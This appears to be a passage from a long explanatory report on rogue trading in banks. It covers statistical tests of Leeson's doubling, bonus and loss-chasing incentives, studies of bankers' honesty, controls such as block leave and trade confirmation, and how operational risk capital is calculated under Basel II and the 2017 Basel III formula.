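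For the second test, Brown and Steenbeek looked at the total number of contracts traded on the Singapore exchange. They reasoned that Leeson traded so much that his doubling should raise this total on the day after his positions lost money. They measured the previous day's loss by subtracting the return on bond futures from the return on Nikkei futures, because he was betting on rising shares and falling bonds.

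Between November 1994 and the collapse, a loss of one percentage point on this measure was associated with about 4,400 extra Nikkei contracts the next day, about 17% more than the roughly 25,800 predicted after a day without a loss. The result was statistically significant, and the researchers took it as strong evidence of doubling.

The evidence looks weaker in the full figures. From July to October 1994, the same loss was associated with about 4,000 extra contracts, nearly as many, although that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In the months after Leeson left, trading also increased following losses, which Brown and Steenbeek attributed to the sale of his positions in a falling market.

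In Leeson's last months, trading also rose after gains, by about 3,200 contracts for each percentage point. This estimate wasn't statistically significant, but its difference from the 4,400 estimated for losses is well within the margin of error. The figures could therefore mean that people traded more after any large price move. The same test on bond futures showed no sign of doubling. Leeson's own trades and his memoir are better evidence than the market totals.

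Leeson also defended his buying as a way to push prices up. The researchers compared Nikkei futures prices in Singapore and Osaka every 15 minutes. Between the Kobe earthquake and his departure, the Singapore price was higher by an average of only 0.7 points, with the index at around 18,000. He may still have moved the market, because other arbitrageurs would have bought in Osaka whenever Singapore became more expensive, raising the price there too.

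### How a bonus rewards risk

A trader can gain from risky bets even if they make no money for the bank on average. Suppose the bonus is a share *b* of any profit, and the trader gets nothing after a loss but doesn't have to pay anything back. The profit follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how widely results vary. Then:

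expected bonus = *b* × *s* ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × *b* × *s*

If a trader receives 10% of any profit, and the standard deviation of profit is €10 million, the expected bonus is €400,000. If the trader takes ten times as much risk, it rises to €4 million. The bank's expected profit before bonuses is zero in both cases, so it is paying the trader only for taking risk. If the trader also had to pay 10% of any loss, the expected bonus would be zero at every level of risk.

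The threat of dismissal normally counters this temptation. Suppose the bank dismisses anyone who loses more than €20 million in a year. An honest trader whose annual results have a standard deviation of €10 million has about a 2% chance of losing that much. If the trader quadruples the risk, the expected bonus also quadruples, but the chance of dismissal rises to 31%.

For a trader who is already hiding a €20 million loss, and whom the bank will dismiss if it finds out, the threat of dismissal has the opposite effect. With a standard deviation of €10 million, the chance of winning the money back within the year is about 2%. With a standard deviation of €40 million, it is 31%. Taking more risk is now the best way to keep the job. If the gamble fails, the loss will be larger, but the bank can dismiss the trader only once. (A larger loss may mean a longer prison sentence, so the extra risk isn't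 entirely free.)

The risk the trader needs also grows with the loss. To have the same 31% chance of recovering €200 million, the trader needs a position with a standard deviation of €400 million. Hidden losses therefore tend to grow even if the trader never thinks of doubling as a strategy.

The argument that traders gamble to escape a loss fits Kerviel in the middle of 2007, when he was hiding a large one, but not at the end of that year, when he was hiding a profit and had no index position left. If escaping a loss had been his only motive, he would have stopped then.

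The bonus formula doesn't explain Kerviel's behavior either. His bonus for 2007 was about 0.7% of the earnings he declared, and he got nothing for the profits he hid. Being discovered would have threatened his job whether he was winning or losing. That risk explains why he hid his trades, but not why he began another huge bet in January 2008, when he could have done nothing.

### Gambling after losses and gains

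The economists Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson published experiments in 1990 that bear on both halves of Kerviel's story. Reading the Markets' *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a blog post for traders, summarizes the results:

| Situation | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person has just lost $30 | Do nothing, or take an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 60% did nothing |
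| The person has just won $30 | The same | 77% took the bet |
| The person has lost money but could now break even | Play safe, or take a gamble that could recover the loss | About 70% gambled |

Most people who had lost $30 turned down a bet that could win back only $9, but became willing to gamble when they had a chance to get back to zero, so the loss alone didn't make them reckless. A trader with no effective limit on the size of a bet always has that chance, since the next bet can be as large as the loss.

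The experiments are less helpful in explaining which gamble a trader will choose. Thaler and Johnson pointed out that losing racegoers tend to bet on long shots at the end of the day. Someone who is $30 down can get even with a $30 bet at even odds or a $2 bet at 15 to 1, and the second bet risks much less money. Leeson did the opposite when he sold options, risking huge losses for small premiums. But he needed the cash, and a trader who expects dismissal anyway has less reason than a racegoer to worry about losing more.

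The willingness to bet after a win is called the house money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. It might explain Kerviel's purchases in January 2008. He had €1.5 billion of profit that nobody at the bank had counted, and he may have felt he could afford to risk it.

A theory in which people take more risk after both losses and gains can fit almost any trader. *Closing a mental account*, a study of how earlier results affect risk-taking, acknowledges that existing theories can account for opposite reactions. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has lost $10 may therefore take an even chance of losing either $20 in total or nothing, rather than accept the $10 loss. The theory predicts that people become cautious with gains, whereas the house money effect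 implies that they become bolder.

The study examines whether it matters if a gain or loss is final or still open. This distinction could be important for rogue traders, because a trader who hides a loss can avoid treating it as final for months or years. Nobody has shown that Leeson or Kerviel thought about their losses this way.

Evidence from professional traders is more relevant than evidence from $9 bets. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who trade for profit rather than on behalf of customers. Those who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to win it back. They were willing to buy at higher prices and sell at lower prices than those available shortly before.

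These were experienced traders in their usual market, so loss-chasing isn't confined to amateurs in a laboratory. But the researchers couldn't assign losses at random, as they could have in an experiment. Taking more risk after a bad morning is also very different from forging a confirmation, so the Chicago results help explain why a hidden loss grows but not why the trader hid it.

### Bankers' honesty

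Some critics blame dishonesty on banking culture. In the best-known test of this idea, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. About half worked in core businesses such as trading and asset management, and the rest in support jobs such as risk management.

The researchers randomly divided the bank employees into two groups. One group of 61 answered seven questions about their work, meant to make them think of themselves as bankers. The other 67 answered questions unrelated to their jobs, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants were paid only if their total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

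Nobody could tell whether an individual was lying, but an honest group should win about 50% of its tosses. The employees who had answered questions about television and similar subjects reported winning 51.6%, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. Those who had answered questions about banking reported 58.2%. If nobody reported a win as a loss, this group reported about one losing toss in six as a win. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of them had cheated.

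The groups differed by about two-thirds of a toss per person, or $13, which was statistically significant but not by a wide margin (p = 0.033). The researchers ran similar experiments with 133 people from other industries and 222 students and found no significant effect, which suggests that thinking about work or banks does not make people in general less honest.

The study is harder to apply to traders because the questions about banking didn't affect employees in core businesses more strongly than support staff, although the core employees were more dishonest overall. Cohn and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that the questions worked by reminding people of competitive pay, which is more common in core businesses. They found more support for materialism as the explanation. Employees who had answered the banking questions agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly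 on financial success, and people who agreed with this tended to report more winning tosses.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment elsewhere and found that reminding bankers of their jobs didn't significantly increase dishonesty. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments, lists this as a failed replication, based only on the paper's abstract.

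The two studies tested different kinds of banks, so it is too simple to say that the 2014 finding failed to replicate. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many institutions worried about what the study might find, and the researchers expected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed to join. Their result is good evidence that the 2014 finding doesn't apply to bankers everywhere, but much weaker evidence about investment banks, where the finding might still be true.

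Even if the coin-toss finding is true, it explains little about rogue trading. Misreporting a coin toss takes a moment, can't be traced and harms no identifiable person. Rogue traders have to deceive colleagues who question them, often for years, and they risk prison. If a quarter of bankers will misreport a coin toss, it doesn't follow that many would become rogue traders.

### Whether firms create rogue traders

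Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, has argued that firms' own incentives produce rogue traders. In this view, a bank that rewards profits without looking closely at how traders make them should expect some traders to break its rules, and it is a mistake to treat a rogue trader as a lone wrongdoer who got past the controls.

The bonus model supports part of this argument and doesn't require traders to be especially greedy. Leeson's proposed bonus was small compared with the amounts he was risking. He also wanted to keep his reputation as a star trader, according to a book by the journalists Gapper and Denton that Brown and Steenbeek cite. Promotion and reputation can work like a bonus, because they rise with reported profits and a trader who starts with little has little to lose. Managers whose bonuses depend on a trader's profits have a similar reason not to ask how he makes them.

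Pay can make rogue trading more common even if most traders with the same pay don't cheat. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 traders on fixed salaries become rogue traders, and that the number rises to 50 when the banks introduce large bonuses. The bonuses have then caused 40 of the 50 cases, although 99.95% of the traders still don't cheat. The honesty of most traders is, however, a good objection to the claim that pay explains why Leeson or Kerviel in particular became a rogue trader.

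Nobody knows whether the real effect is anything like that large. Finding out would require comparing otherwise similar traders on different kinds of pay. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that bonuses encourage excessive risk, since that follows from the mathematics, but it is much less certain that they cause many people to hide it.

Krawiec's argument is more persuasive about how firms respond to small violations, since Kerviel got a higher limit and Adoboli got pay rises after breaking the rules. The objection that most traders have the same pay is weaker here, because most traders presumably aren't encouraged this way after breaking the rules. But some of Kerviel's colleagues also regularly exceeded their limits, and the bank's inquiries didn't accuse any of them of building a hidden position worth billions.

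## Separation of duties, block leave and supervision: rules and results

The main controls against rogue trading are older than the famous cases. Daiwa's New York branch had written rules dividing its front and back offices by June 1984, and Barings' auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson six months before the bank collapsed. After each scandal, regulators mostly repeated advice that banks already had, adding detail that very rarely became law.

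### What regulators told banks to do

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37) calls for employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfer, to stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It mentions "recent events involving significant trading losses caused by illegal activities" but names no bank. Daiwa was probably one of the cases behind it, since the Federal Reserve issued the guidance on 20 December 1996, ten months after Daiwa pleaded guilty, and sent it to foreign banks as well as American ones.

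BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*, an advice page for American bankers, reports that no law or Federal Reserve regulation covers vacations, so SR 96-37 is only guidance. The guidance is still current. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Reserve removed references to reputational risk from its attachment but kept the two-week absence.

In response to Société Générale's loss, Britain's FSA spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London, and in March 2008 it published advice in issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch. It told banks to consider whether they encouraged traders to take two-week holidays and kept front-office staff properly separate from the middle and back offices. The Independent's *Trading security* (2008) had reported in February that the regulator was concerned because some London banks still didn't enforce two-week holidays.

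Issue 29 of the FSA's Market Watch letter followed on 30 October 2008, according to Katten's *London Update* (2008). Further visits had reassured the FSA, but the banks had identified possible gaps in compulsory leave, access to computer systems, and the handling of canceled and corrected trades (*FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*). By December 2008, Adoboli was hiding trades at UBS, where reports on canceled trades later failed to reach the right supervisor.

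Both newsletters were advice. The FSA no longer exists, and it is unclear how much weight its successor, the FCA, would give them. The FCA is more likely to penalise a London bank for weak controls generally, as it did Macquarie in 2024, than for ignoring a particular newsletter.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the EU's national regulators, went into much more detail in its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities* (2010), which contain 17 principles on governance, internal controls and reporting. The guidelines are based on an EU directive that required every bank to have clear lines of responsibility and adequate internal controls. But they work by "comply or explain", meaning that a national regulator either applies them or explains why it doesn't. The deadline for applying them was the end of June 2011,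 according to *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*.

The EU later repealed the directive, which left the status of the guidelines uncertain. Asked about this in October 2023, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which had replaced CEBS, pointed to its earlier answer, *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors*. Under that answer, such guidelines apply "unless expressly repealed", so these probably still apply in 2026.

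The newest text is a statement of good practice from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body funded by its member firms. FMSB published the final version on 9 October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FMSB statement of good practice on unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025). The July draft, FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), is explicitly voluntary. It lists avoiding compulsory vacation as a suspicious behavior but doesn't tell banks to make vacations compulsory.

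| Source | Date | Case cited | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Banking Supervision | July 1995 | Barings | Recommendations of an inquiry |
| Federal Reserve, SR 96-37 | December 1996 | None named | Current guidance |
| FSA, Market Watch 25 and 29 | March and October 2008 | Société Générale | Old advice; current weight unclear |
| CEBS | October 2010 | None named | Guidelines, probably still applicable |
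| FMSB | October 2025 | None named in the draft | Voluntary industry statement |

CEBS deliberately avoided naming cases. Its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) explains that CEBS removed an example from the draft because it did not want to analyze particular losses, partly for confidentiality.

### How the controls work

With separate reporting lines, traders and settlement staff answer to different managers, so a trader's boss can't decide a settlement clerk's bonus or order the clerk to accept an entry. The FMSB draft applies the same idea to computer access. Someone who moves from settlements to trading should not keep permissions that would let them do both jobs. CEBS originally proposed that banks "guarantee" the separation, but changed this to "provide for" after banks objected that nobody could guarantee it. The objection was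 reasonable, since Kerviel's assistant reported to the operations division and still entered false trades.

When the back office confirms a trade with the other party, it should use contact details that the trader didn't supply. If the full paperwork takes time, CEBS suggested considering a quicker step called affirmation, which establishes only that the trade exists. A separate confirmation is unnecessary if a settlement system automatically matches both parties' records.

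Banks resisted the proposal to have control staff handle confirmations without involving the front office. They said they couldn't resolve problems without the traders, and CEBS agreed that control staff could consult traders as long as the control staff remained accountable. This makes sense for typing errors, but it also gives a rogue trader a chance to explain away a false trade. Asking the counterparty before the trader would be safer.

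When two desks of the same company trade with each other, there is no outside party to confirm the trade. Banks told CEBS that they often used other checks for these trades, and CEBS adjusted the text in response. The simplest check is to match internal purchases with internal sales, which UBS failed to do effectively.

Reports on canceled, amended and late trades are useful only if they allow for how much each person trades. If one trader enters 2,000 trades a month and cancels 40, while another enters 300 and cancels 30, the first has more cancellations but a cancellation rate of 2%, compared with 10% for the second. A reviewer should also look at what replaced each canceled trade. An honest correction usually leaves a similar trade, with the right price or quantity, that the counterparty will confirm, whereas a rogue trader often replaces one false trade with another.

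The FMSB draft recommends combining warning signs from different departments for each trader. Société Générale's experience supports this. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel over about 20 months, or nearly four a month. The market risk team raised 25 of them, so on its own it saw only slightly more than one a month.

A false sale frees up a net limit but uses up a gross one. Suppose a desk's genuine arbitrage consists of €300 million bought and €300 million sold, and its gross limit is €800 million. Every euro of hidden futures needs a euro of false sales, so the largest position a trader can hide is:

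(€800 million − €600 million) ÷ 2 = €100 million

If genuine business falls to €200 million in total, the trader can hide €300 million. The bank therefore has to lower the limit when business is slow. Banks told CEBS that controlling positions trader by trader was impractical. The final guidelines still called for limits on the value that each trader can buy and sell, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010).

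A reviewer outside the front office checks for unexplained profit by calculating what a desk should have earned from its recorded positions. Suppose a desk holds $40 million of index futures and the index rises 0.5%. The desk should gain $200,000, plus $50,000 in client commissions. If it reports $900,000, the reviewer has to find out where the other $650,000 came from. CEBS wanted banks to understand the sources of their profits but let them concentrate on large amounts.

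This check misses traders who hide their profits if reviewers apply it only to total profit. Kerviel's false trades canceled most of his gains, so a reviewer needed to see the profit on his futures separately and ask how he could have made it within the desk's limit.

### Block leave step by step

The Federal Reserve recommends compulsory absence because it believes most internal frauds require the offender to be constantly present. The FSA thought leave could also deter traders from hiding positions, according to Professional Adviser's *Encourage holidays to avoid Soc Gen repeat*.

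The bank first decides which jobs are sensitive. The detailed guidance, reissued as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), covers people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or change its books, and anyone who can influence those people. It particularly emphasizes traders who also have back-office duties, which was the problem with both Leeson and Iguchi.

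Suppose a trader has bought €100 million of futures and hidden them with a false forward due to start in ten days. Her leave begins on a Friday evening:

1. The bank blocks her access to its systems, including from home. It also tells her colleagues not to carry out her instructions, because otherwise she could keep the false records going by telephone.
2. On Monday a substitute takes over her daily work, including her messages. The Federal Reserve considers this step the most important.
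3. On Wednesday the market falls 2%, and a clerk asks why the desk has paid €2 million in margin without reporting a loss. The trader would have had an answer ready, but the substitute has to look for one.
4. The following Monday the back office prepares to confirm the forward. The trader would have canceled it by now and entered another. The substitute leaves it alone, and the other bank says it has no such trade.

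Timing is a serious weakness of block leave. If a trader enters a forward with a start date 30 days away just before she leaves, the back office may not try to confirm it until after she returns. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, two weeks is only the minimum, and the absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. A bank that enforces only the two-week minimum gives traders an easy way around the rule.

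The choice of dates matters too. Leeson cleared account 88888 at most month-ends, so a holiday from the 3rd to the 17th would not have interfered with those entries. If a trader has to maintain a false record once every 30 days and the bank picks a 14-day absence at random, the chance that the absence includes the crucial day is:

14 ÷ 30 ≈ 47%

If the substitute notices the problem half the time, the chance of discovery is about 23% a year, or 74% over five years. If the trader chooses the dates, that chance could be close to zero. The Federal Reserve doesn't ask banks to choose the dates, though the rule would be considerably stronger if it did.

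A substitute may also leave difficult questions for the trader to answer after returning. Barings similarly let Leeson draft the reply to the Singapore exchange's complaint of January 1995. An accomplice can defeat block leave more directly by maintaining the false entries while the trader is away.

The guidance allows exceptions, which managers must document and report to internal audit. Exceptions are risky because a trader hiding something has a good reason to ask for one. Kerviel's manager accepted his personal reasons for avoiding holidays. Small banks can rotate assignments continuously instead of requiring leave. Where labor law makes compulsory leave difficult, CEBS allowed a "desk holiday", during which the employee has no access to front-office systems. This offers some protection, but an employee who is still in the building can easily help the substitute explain away a suspicious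 trade.

### Evidence that the controls work

Telephone calls to supposed counterparties exposed the false trades at both Société Générale and Allfirst. Such calls can expose false trades because a bank that never agreed to a trade has no record of it and usually no reason to claim that it did. The case for direct confirmation therefore doesn't depend much on statistics.

Block leave is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the substitute notices. The Federal Reserve gives no figures to support its claim that most frauds need the offender's constant presence. The FSA's favorable findings in October 2008 came from informal visits and covered only which controls banks were improving, so they can't show whether those improvements reduced rogue trading.

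Surveys of detected frauds provide further evidence. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated and compares losses at organizations with and without particular controls, including job rotation and mandatory vacation. The cases come from many industries, not just trading.

Lower losses at organizations with mandatory leave wouldn't prove that the leave reduced them. Organizations that require leave may also have better accountants, more careful managers and stronger checks on payments. In the invented figures below, leave has no effect. With or without mandatory leave, the average fraud costs $50,000 where other controls are strong and $200,000 where they are weak.

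| | Frauds at organizations with strong other controls | Frauds at organizations with weak other controls | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave required | 80 | 20 | $80,000 |
| Leave not required | 20 | 80 | $170,000 |

The average loss is 53% lower where leave is required, but only because most of those organizations also have other strong controls. Researchers could correct for this by comparing organizations with similar controls, if they could measure all the important ones. They often can't measure how willing managers are to question a star employee, for example.

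Surveys of this kind also leave out frauds that nobody found. If compulsory leave exposes large frauds that would otherwise stay secret, organizations that require it will report more large losses, which could make leave look worse than it is. The difference in a survey could therefore be too high or too low.

A large bank could test more directly whether leave exposes hidden problems by sending a randomly chosen half of its traders on leave without notice. But if one trader in 5,000 is hiding a large position, a bank with 2,000 traders would have only 0.4 such traders on average. The study would therefore need to count more common problems, such as undeclared limit breaches or wrongly valued positions, and assume that leave works similarly against large frauds.

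Another method is to plant false trades and see whether the controls catch them. In 2010, banks warned CEBS that putting fictitious deals into their systems could create significant risks, and CEBS replied that it didn't intend to require such tests regularly. The 2025 FMSB draft is more favorable and suggests that firms may want to simulate unauthorized trading, depending on their size and complexity.

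If a bank planted 20 false trades and its staff caught 12, the detection rate would be 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planted trades are also easier to catch than a real trader who knows the controls and invents explanations. Even so, such a test could have revealed in 2010 that UBS was not confirming trades with deferred settlement. The bank's review of written improvements that December did not reveal this.

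### Costs and deference to traders

Banks complained to CEBS that the draft guidelines were too detailed and that tracking every transaction from start to finish would be very burdensome. CEBS agreed that banks didn't need a system that could do this at the push of a button, but maintained that the guidelines reflected sound practice and imposed no undue burden. Its published summary gives no cost figures from either side.

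Société Générale's spending gives some idea of the cost for a large bank. It expected to spend more than €100 million on new controls after losing €4.9 billion. Ignoring any smaller losses they prevent, controls costing €100 million are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of another loss that size by about two percentage points:

€100 million ÷ €4.9 billion ≈ 2%

Block leave should be much cheaper. An eight-person desk needs 16 weeks of cover a year, about a third of one employee's working time, and most of the staff would take holidays anyway. The main extra cost is a substitute who understands the job well enough to do it properly, since one who doesn't will probably also miss a false trade.

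A more serious objection is that separation of duties achieves little if control staff defer to traders, as they did at UBS and Société Générale. Having a clerk report to a different manager doesn't give the clerk the knowledge or status to tell a profitable trader that an answer isn't good enough.

Recent rules partly address this. CEBS insisted on sufficient staffing in control functions, although banks objected that regulators shouldn't direct staffing. The FMSB draft calls for independent control staff with enough skill and authority to challenge traders, and for ways to report concerns outside an employee's chain of command. It also recommends the same penalties for unauthorized trading whether it makes or loses money. But the draft makes the heads of the trading businesses ultimately responsible for the controls. This makes it harder for them to blame others after a scandal, although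 they also benefit most from a trader's profits.

The objection applies much less to controls that don't require an employee to win an argument. The FMSB draft distinguishes a soft block, such as a warning that the trader can dismiss, from a hard block, which stops the trade. If Société Générale's system had refused trades without a named counterparty, Kerviel couldn't have entered his 620 false futures in that form, however persuasive he was. He would probably have tried another method, and the bank would have needed a separate way to handle clients not yet in its database. The draft also lets senior managers release some hard blocks, so a trader who can persuade them may still be able to make the trade.

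## Operational risk capital from Basel II to Basel III

Regulators have also prepared for rogue traders whom a bank's controls miss, by requiring banks to hold capital against operational risk. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business. The bank doesn't have to repay it, so capital can absorb losses that would otherwise fall on depositors and other lenders. (Holding capital doesn't mean locking up cash. A bank that must hold €3 billion has to fund at least that much of its business with shareholders' money instead of borrowing.)

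The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bankers set up in 1974. It has no legal power over banks, but national regulators usually adopt its standards. Its 1988 accord required capital equal to 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Basel II, which the committee proposed in June 1999, added a separate requirement for operational risk.

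### Whether Barings and Daiwa caused the requirement

The usual account is that the scandals of the 1990s forced regulators to act. GlobalCapital's *Operational Risk Measurement and Pricing* dates the interest in measuring operational risk to the "huge losses" at Barings and Sumitomo. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues instead in *The Invention of Operational Risk* (a 2003 working paper, published as a journal article in 2005) that regulators were already discussing the subject and used Barings and Daiwa to give it a history. He notes that an American committee on internal control had used the term "operations risk" in 1991, and that the Basel Committee was already rethinking its 1988 accord.

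Power's evidence about timing is weaker than his conclusion. He looked at the annual reports of ten large banks and found that only two had mentioned operational risk before 1998, three years after Barings collapsed. The term existed before the scandals, but the scandals may well have helped it spread.

The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998) summarizes interviews with about thirty large banks. It mentions losses from dealers and other staff "exceeding their authority", so the committee clearly had rogue trading in mind, though the paper names neither Barings nor Daiwa. Most of the banks thought it was too early for regulators to prescribe a way of measuring operational risk.

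The size of the requirement is better evidence for Power's view. The committee first proposed that operational risk make up 20% of minimum capital, based on banks' existing practice, and later cut this to 12%. It based neither figure on rogue traders' losses. According to *The human condition*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, regulators mainly wanted to cover mistakes in processing trades.

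The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, suggested a different motive. He thought the new requirement was partly a disguised way to replace the capital that banks would no longer need once Basel II let them use more sophisticated measures of their other risks. His view fits the committee's aim of keeping total capital in the banking system about the same.

The Barings and Daiwa scandals probably helped win support for a capital requirement for operational risk. A Price Waterhouse consultant told The Independent that companies were often dismissive of operational risk at first but tended to "sit up" when they heard how often it contributed to corporate failures. But nobody has shown that the scandals caused the requirement, and they seem to have had little influence on its size.

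### The official definition

In 1998 many banks still defined operational risk as anything that wasn't market risk (losses from price changes) or credit risk (losses from borrowers who don't repay). The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* now defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". An earlier version of the committee's definition covered "direct or indirect loss", according to American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*.

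The definition of operational risk includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. UBS's fine over Adoboli's trading therefore counts as an operational loss, as does the trading loss itself, but the definition doesn't cover any business UBS lost because clients no longer trusted it.

The committee divides operational losses into seven types. One is internal fraud, which has two subdivisions, unauthorized activity and theft and fraud. Unauthorized activity includes deliberately unreported transactions, deliberately misvalued positions, and unauthorized kinds of transaction that lose money. Under these headings, some of the events in earlier cases would fall as follows:

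| Event | Type of loss |
|---|---|
| Leeson hides futures positions from Barings | Internal fraud: unauthorized activity |
| Iguchi sells customers' bonds | Internal fraud: theft and fraud |
| Hamanaka manipulates the copper price | Clients, products and business practices |
| A clerk enters 5,000 contracts instead of 500 by mistake | Execution, delivery and process management |

The right type can depend on intent. UBS staff attributed Adoboli's breaks to untidy record-keeping, which belongs in the last row, but they were signs of unauthorized activity.

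### Basel II's three methods

Under Basel II, banks could calculate their operational risk capital requirement in three ways. The basic indicator approach set it at 15% of a bank's average annual gross income over three years. Gross income is roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before staff and other running costs.

The standardized approach divided that income among eight business lines and applied a different percentage to each. Retail banking had a rate of 12%, commercial banking 15%, and trading and sales 18%. Suppose a bank earns €1.5 billion a year from retail banking and €0.5 billion from trading:

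- **Basic indicator approach:** €2 billion × 15% = €300 million
- **Standardized approach:** (€1.5 billion × 12%) + (€0.5 billion × 18%) = €270 million

The Basel Committee treated income as a rough measure of a business's size and therefore of its likely operational losses. But controls had no effect on the calculation. Two trading desks with the same income needed the same capital, even if one confirmed every trade with the counterparty and the other confirmed none. A bad trading year could reduce the requirement by lowering the bank's average income.

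The third method, the advanced measurement approach, let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate the total operational loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand.

### How a bank models its losses

Such a model combines frequency, the number of losses in a year, with severity, the size of each loss. Lucas, in *Operational Risk*, compares the mathematics to that of insurance. A typical calculation goes like this:

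1. The bank uses past losses to estimate how many it suffers in an average year and how much that number varies.
2. It estimates the chances that a single loss will be small, large or enormous.
3. A computer simulates a year by drawing a random number of losses, giving each a random size and adding them up.
4. It repeats this a million times and finds the total that only 1,000 of the simulated years exceed.

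The second step causes the most trouble. Operational losses may follow a power law, in which enormous losses are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In a simple version, the proportion of losses above €1 million that also exceed €*x* million is:

*x*^(−α)

The higher the number α, the more quickly large losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, one in ten of these losses exceeds €10 million and one in a hundred exceeds €100 million.

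If a bank has λ losses above €1 million in an average year, it should expect λ × *x*^(−α) losses above €*x* million. Setting this equal to one in a thousand gives approximately the amount of capital it needs:

capital ≈ €1 million × (1,000 × λ)^(1/α)

Suppose the bank has had 50 such losses in ten years, so λ is 5. A standard way to estimate α is to divide the number of losses by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes in millions of euros. If that sum is 40, α is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. The bank then suffers one more loss of €4.9 billion, the same size as Kerviel's. The logarithm of 4,900 is about 8.5, so α falls to 51 ÷ 48.5 ≈ 1.05.

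| | Before the huge loss | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above €1 million in ten years | 50 | 51 |
| Losses a year (λ) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Estimate of α | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Capital required | €0.9 billion | €3.4 billion |

One additional loss almost quadruples the requirement. The bank was just as vulnerable the day before it discovered the loss, when its model produced the much lower figure. It may even be safer afterward, if it has fixed the controls that failed.

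Banks can't gather enough data to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year event by recording their own losses for a few more years. They can borrow data from other banks, but they then have to decide whether a loss like Société Générale's could happen to them. Power pointed out that shared data also defeats part of the purpose of using a bank's own model, which is to measure that bank's particular risks. Banks also had competitive reasons to keep their losses confidential.

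### The 2017 formula

In December 2017 the committee replaced all three methods with a new standardized approach, as part of the Basel III reforms. The new approach has two main parts, a measure of the bank's size and an adjustment for its past losses.

The measure of size, called the business indicator, adds together three-year averages of a bank's income from interest, leases and dividends; its fees and other operating items; and its trading and investment results. Trading losses count as positive amounts, so a €1 billion loss raises the indicator as much as a €1 billion profit. Under the earlier rules, a bad trading year could lower the capital requirement.

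The bank then applies percentages to the indicator in bands, much like income tax:

| Part of the business indicator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 billion | 12% |
| From €1 billion to €30 billion | 15% |
| Above €30 billion | 18% |

For an invented bank with an indicator of €20 billion, the result, called the business indicator component, is:

(€1 billion × 12%) + (€19 billion × 15%) = €2.97 billion

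The bank multiplies this by the internal loss multiplier, which depends on its operational losses over the previous ten years. The loss component is 15 times the average annual loss, and the multiplier is:

ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is 1. It rises and falls with losses, but less than proportionally. The table shows the result for the invented bank at three levels of loss. In the last row, the bank normally loses €100 million a year but has also had one €4.9 billion loss within the ten years, which adds €490 million to its annual average.

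| Average annual loss | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 0.83 | €2.47 billion |
| €198 million | €2.97 billion | 1.00 | €2.97 billion |
| €590 million | €8.85 billion | 1.41 | €4.20 billion |

The loss raises the requirement by 70%, assuming the business indicator doesn't change. In the earlier model, a loss of the same size almost quadrupled it. The 2017 formula is therefore much more stable, but it still can't identify a vulnerable bank before the loss.

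National regulators can also set the multiplier at 1 for every bank, so that it doesn't adjust the requirement for past losses. Banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less normally have a multiplier of 1 anyway.

### The rules in 2026

The EU has applied the new approach since January 2025 and set the multiplier at 1. British banks still use Basel II's three methods. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which sets their capital rules, published near-final rules in December 2023 that would replace those methods, according to Katalysys' *UK Basel 3.1*. It then planned to introduce the new rules in July 2025 but later postponed them until January 2027. The regulator also chose a multiplier of 1.

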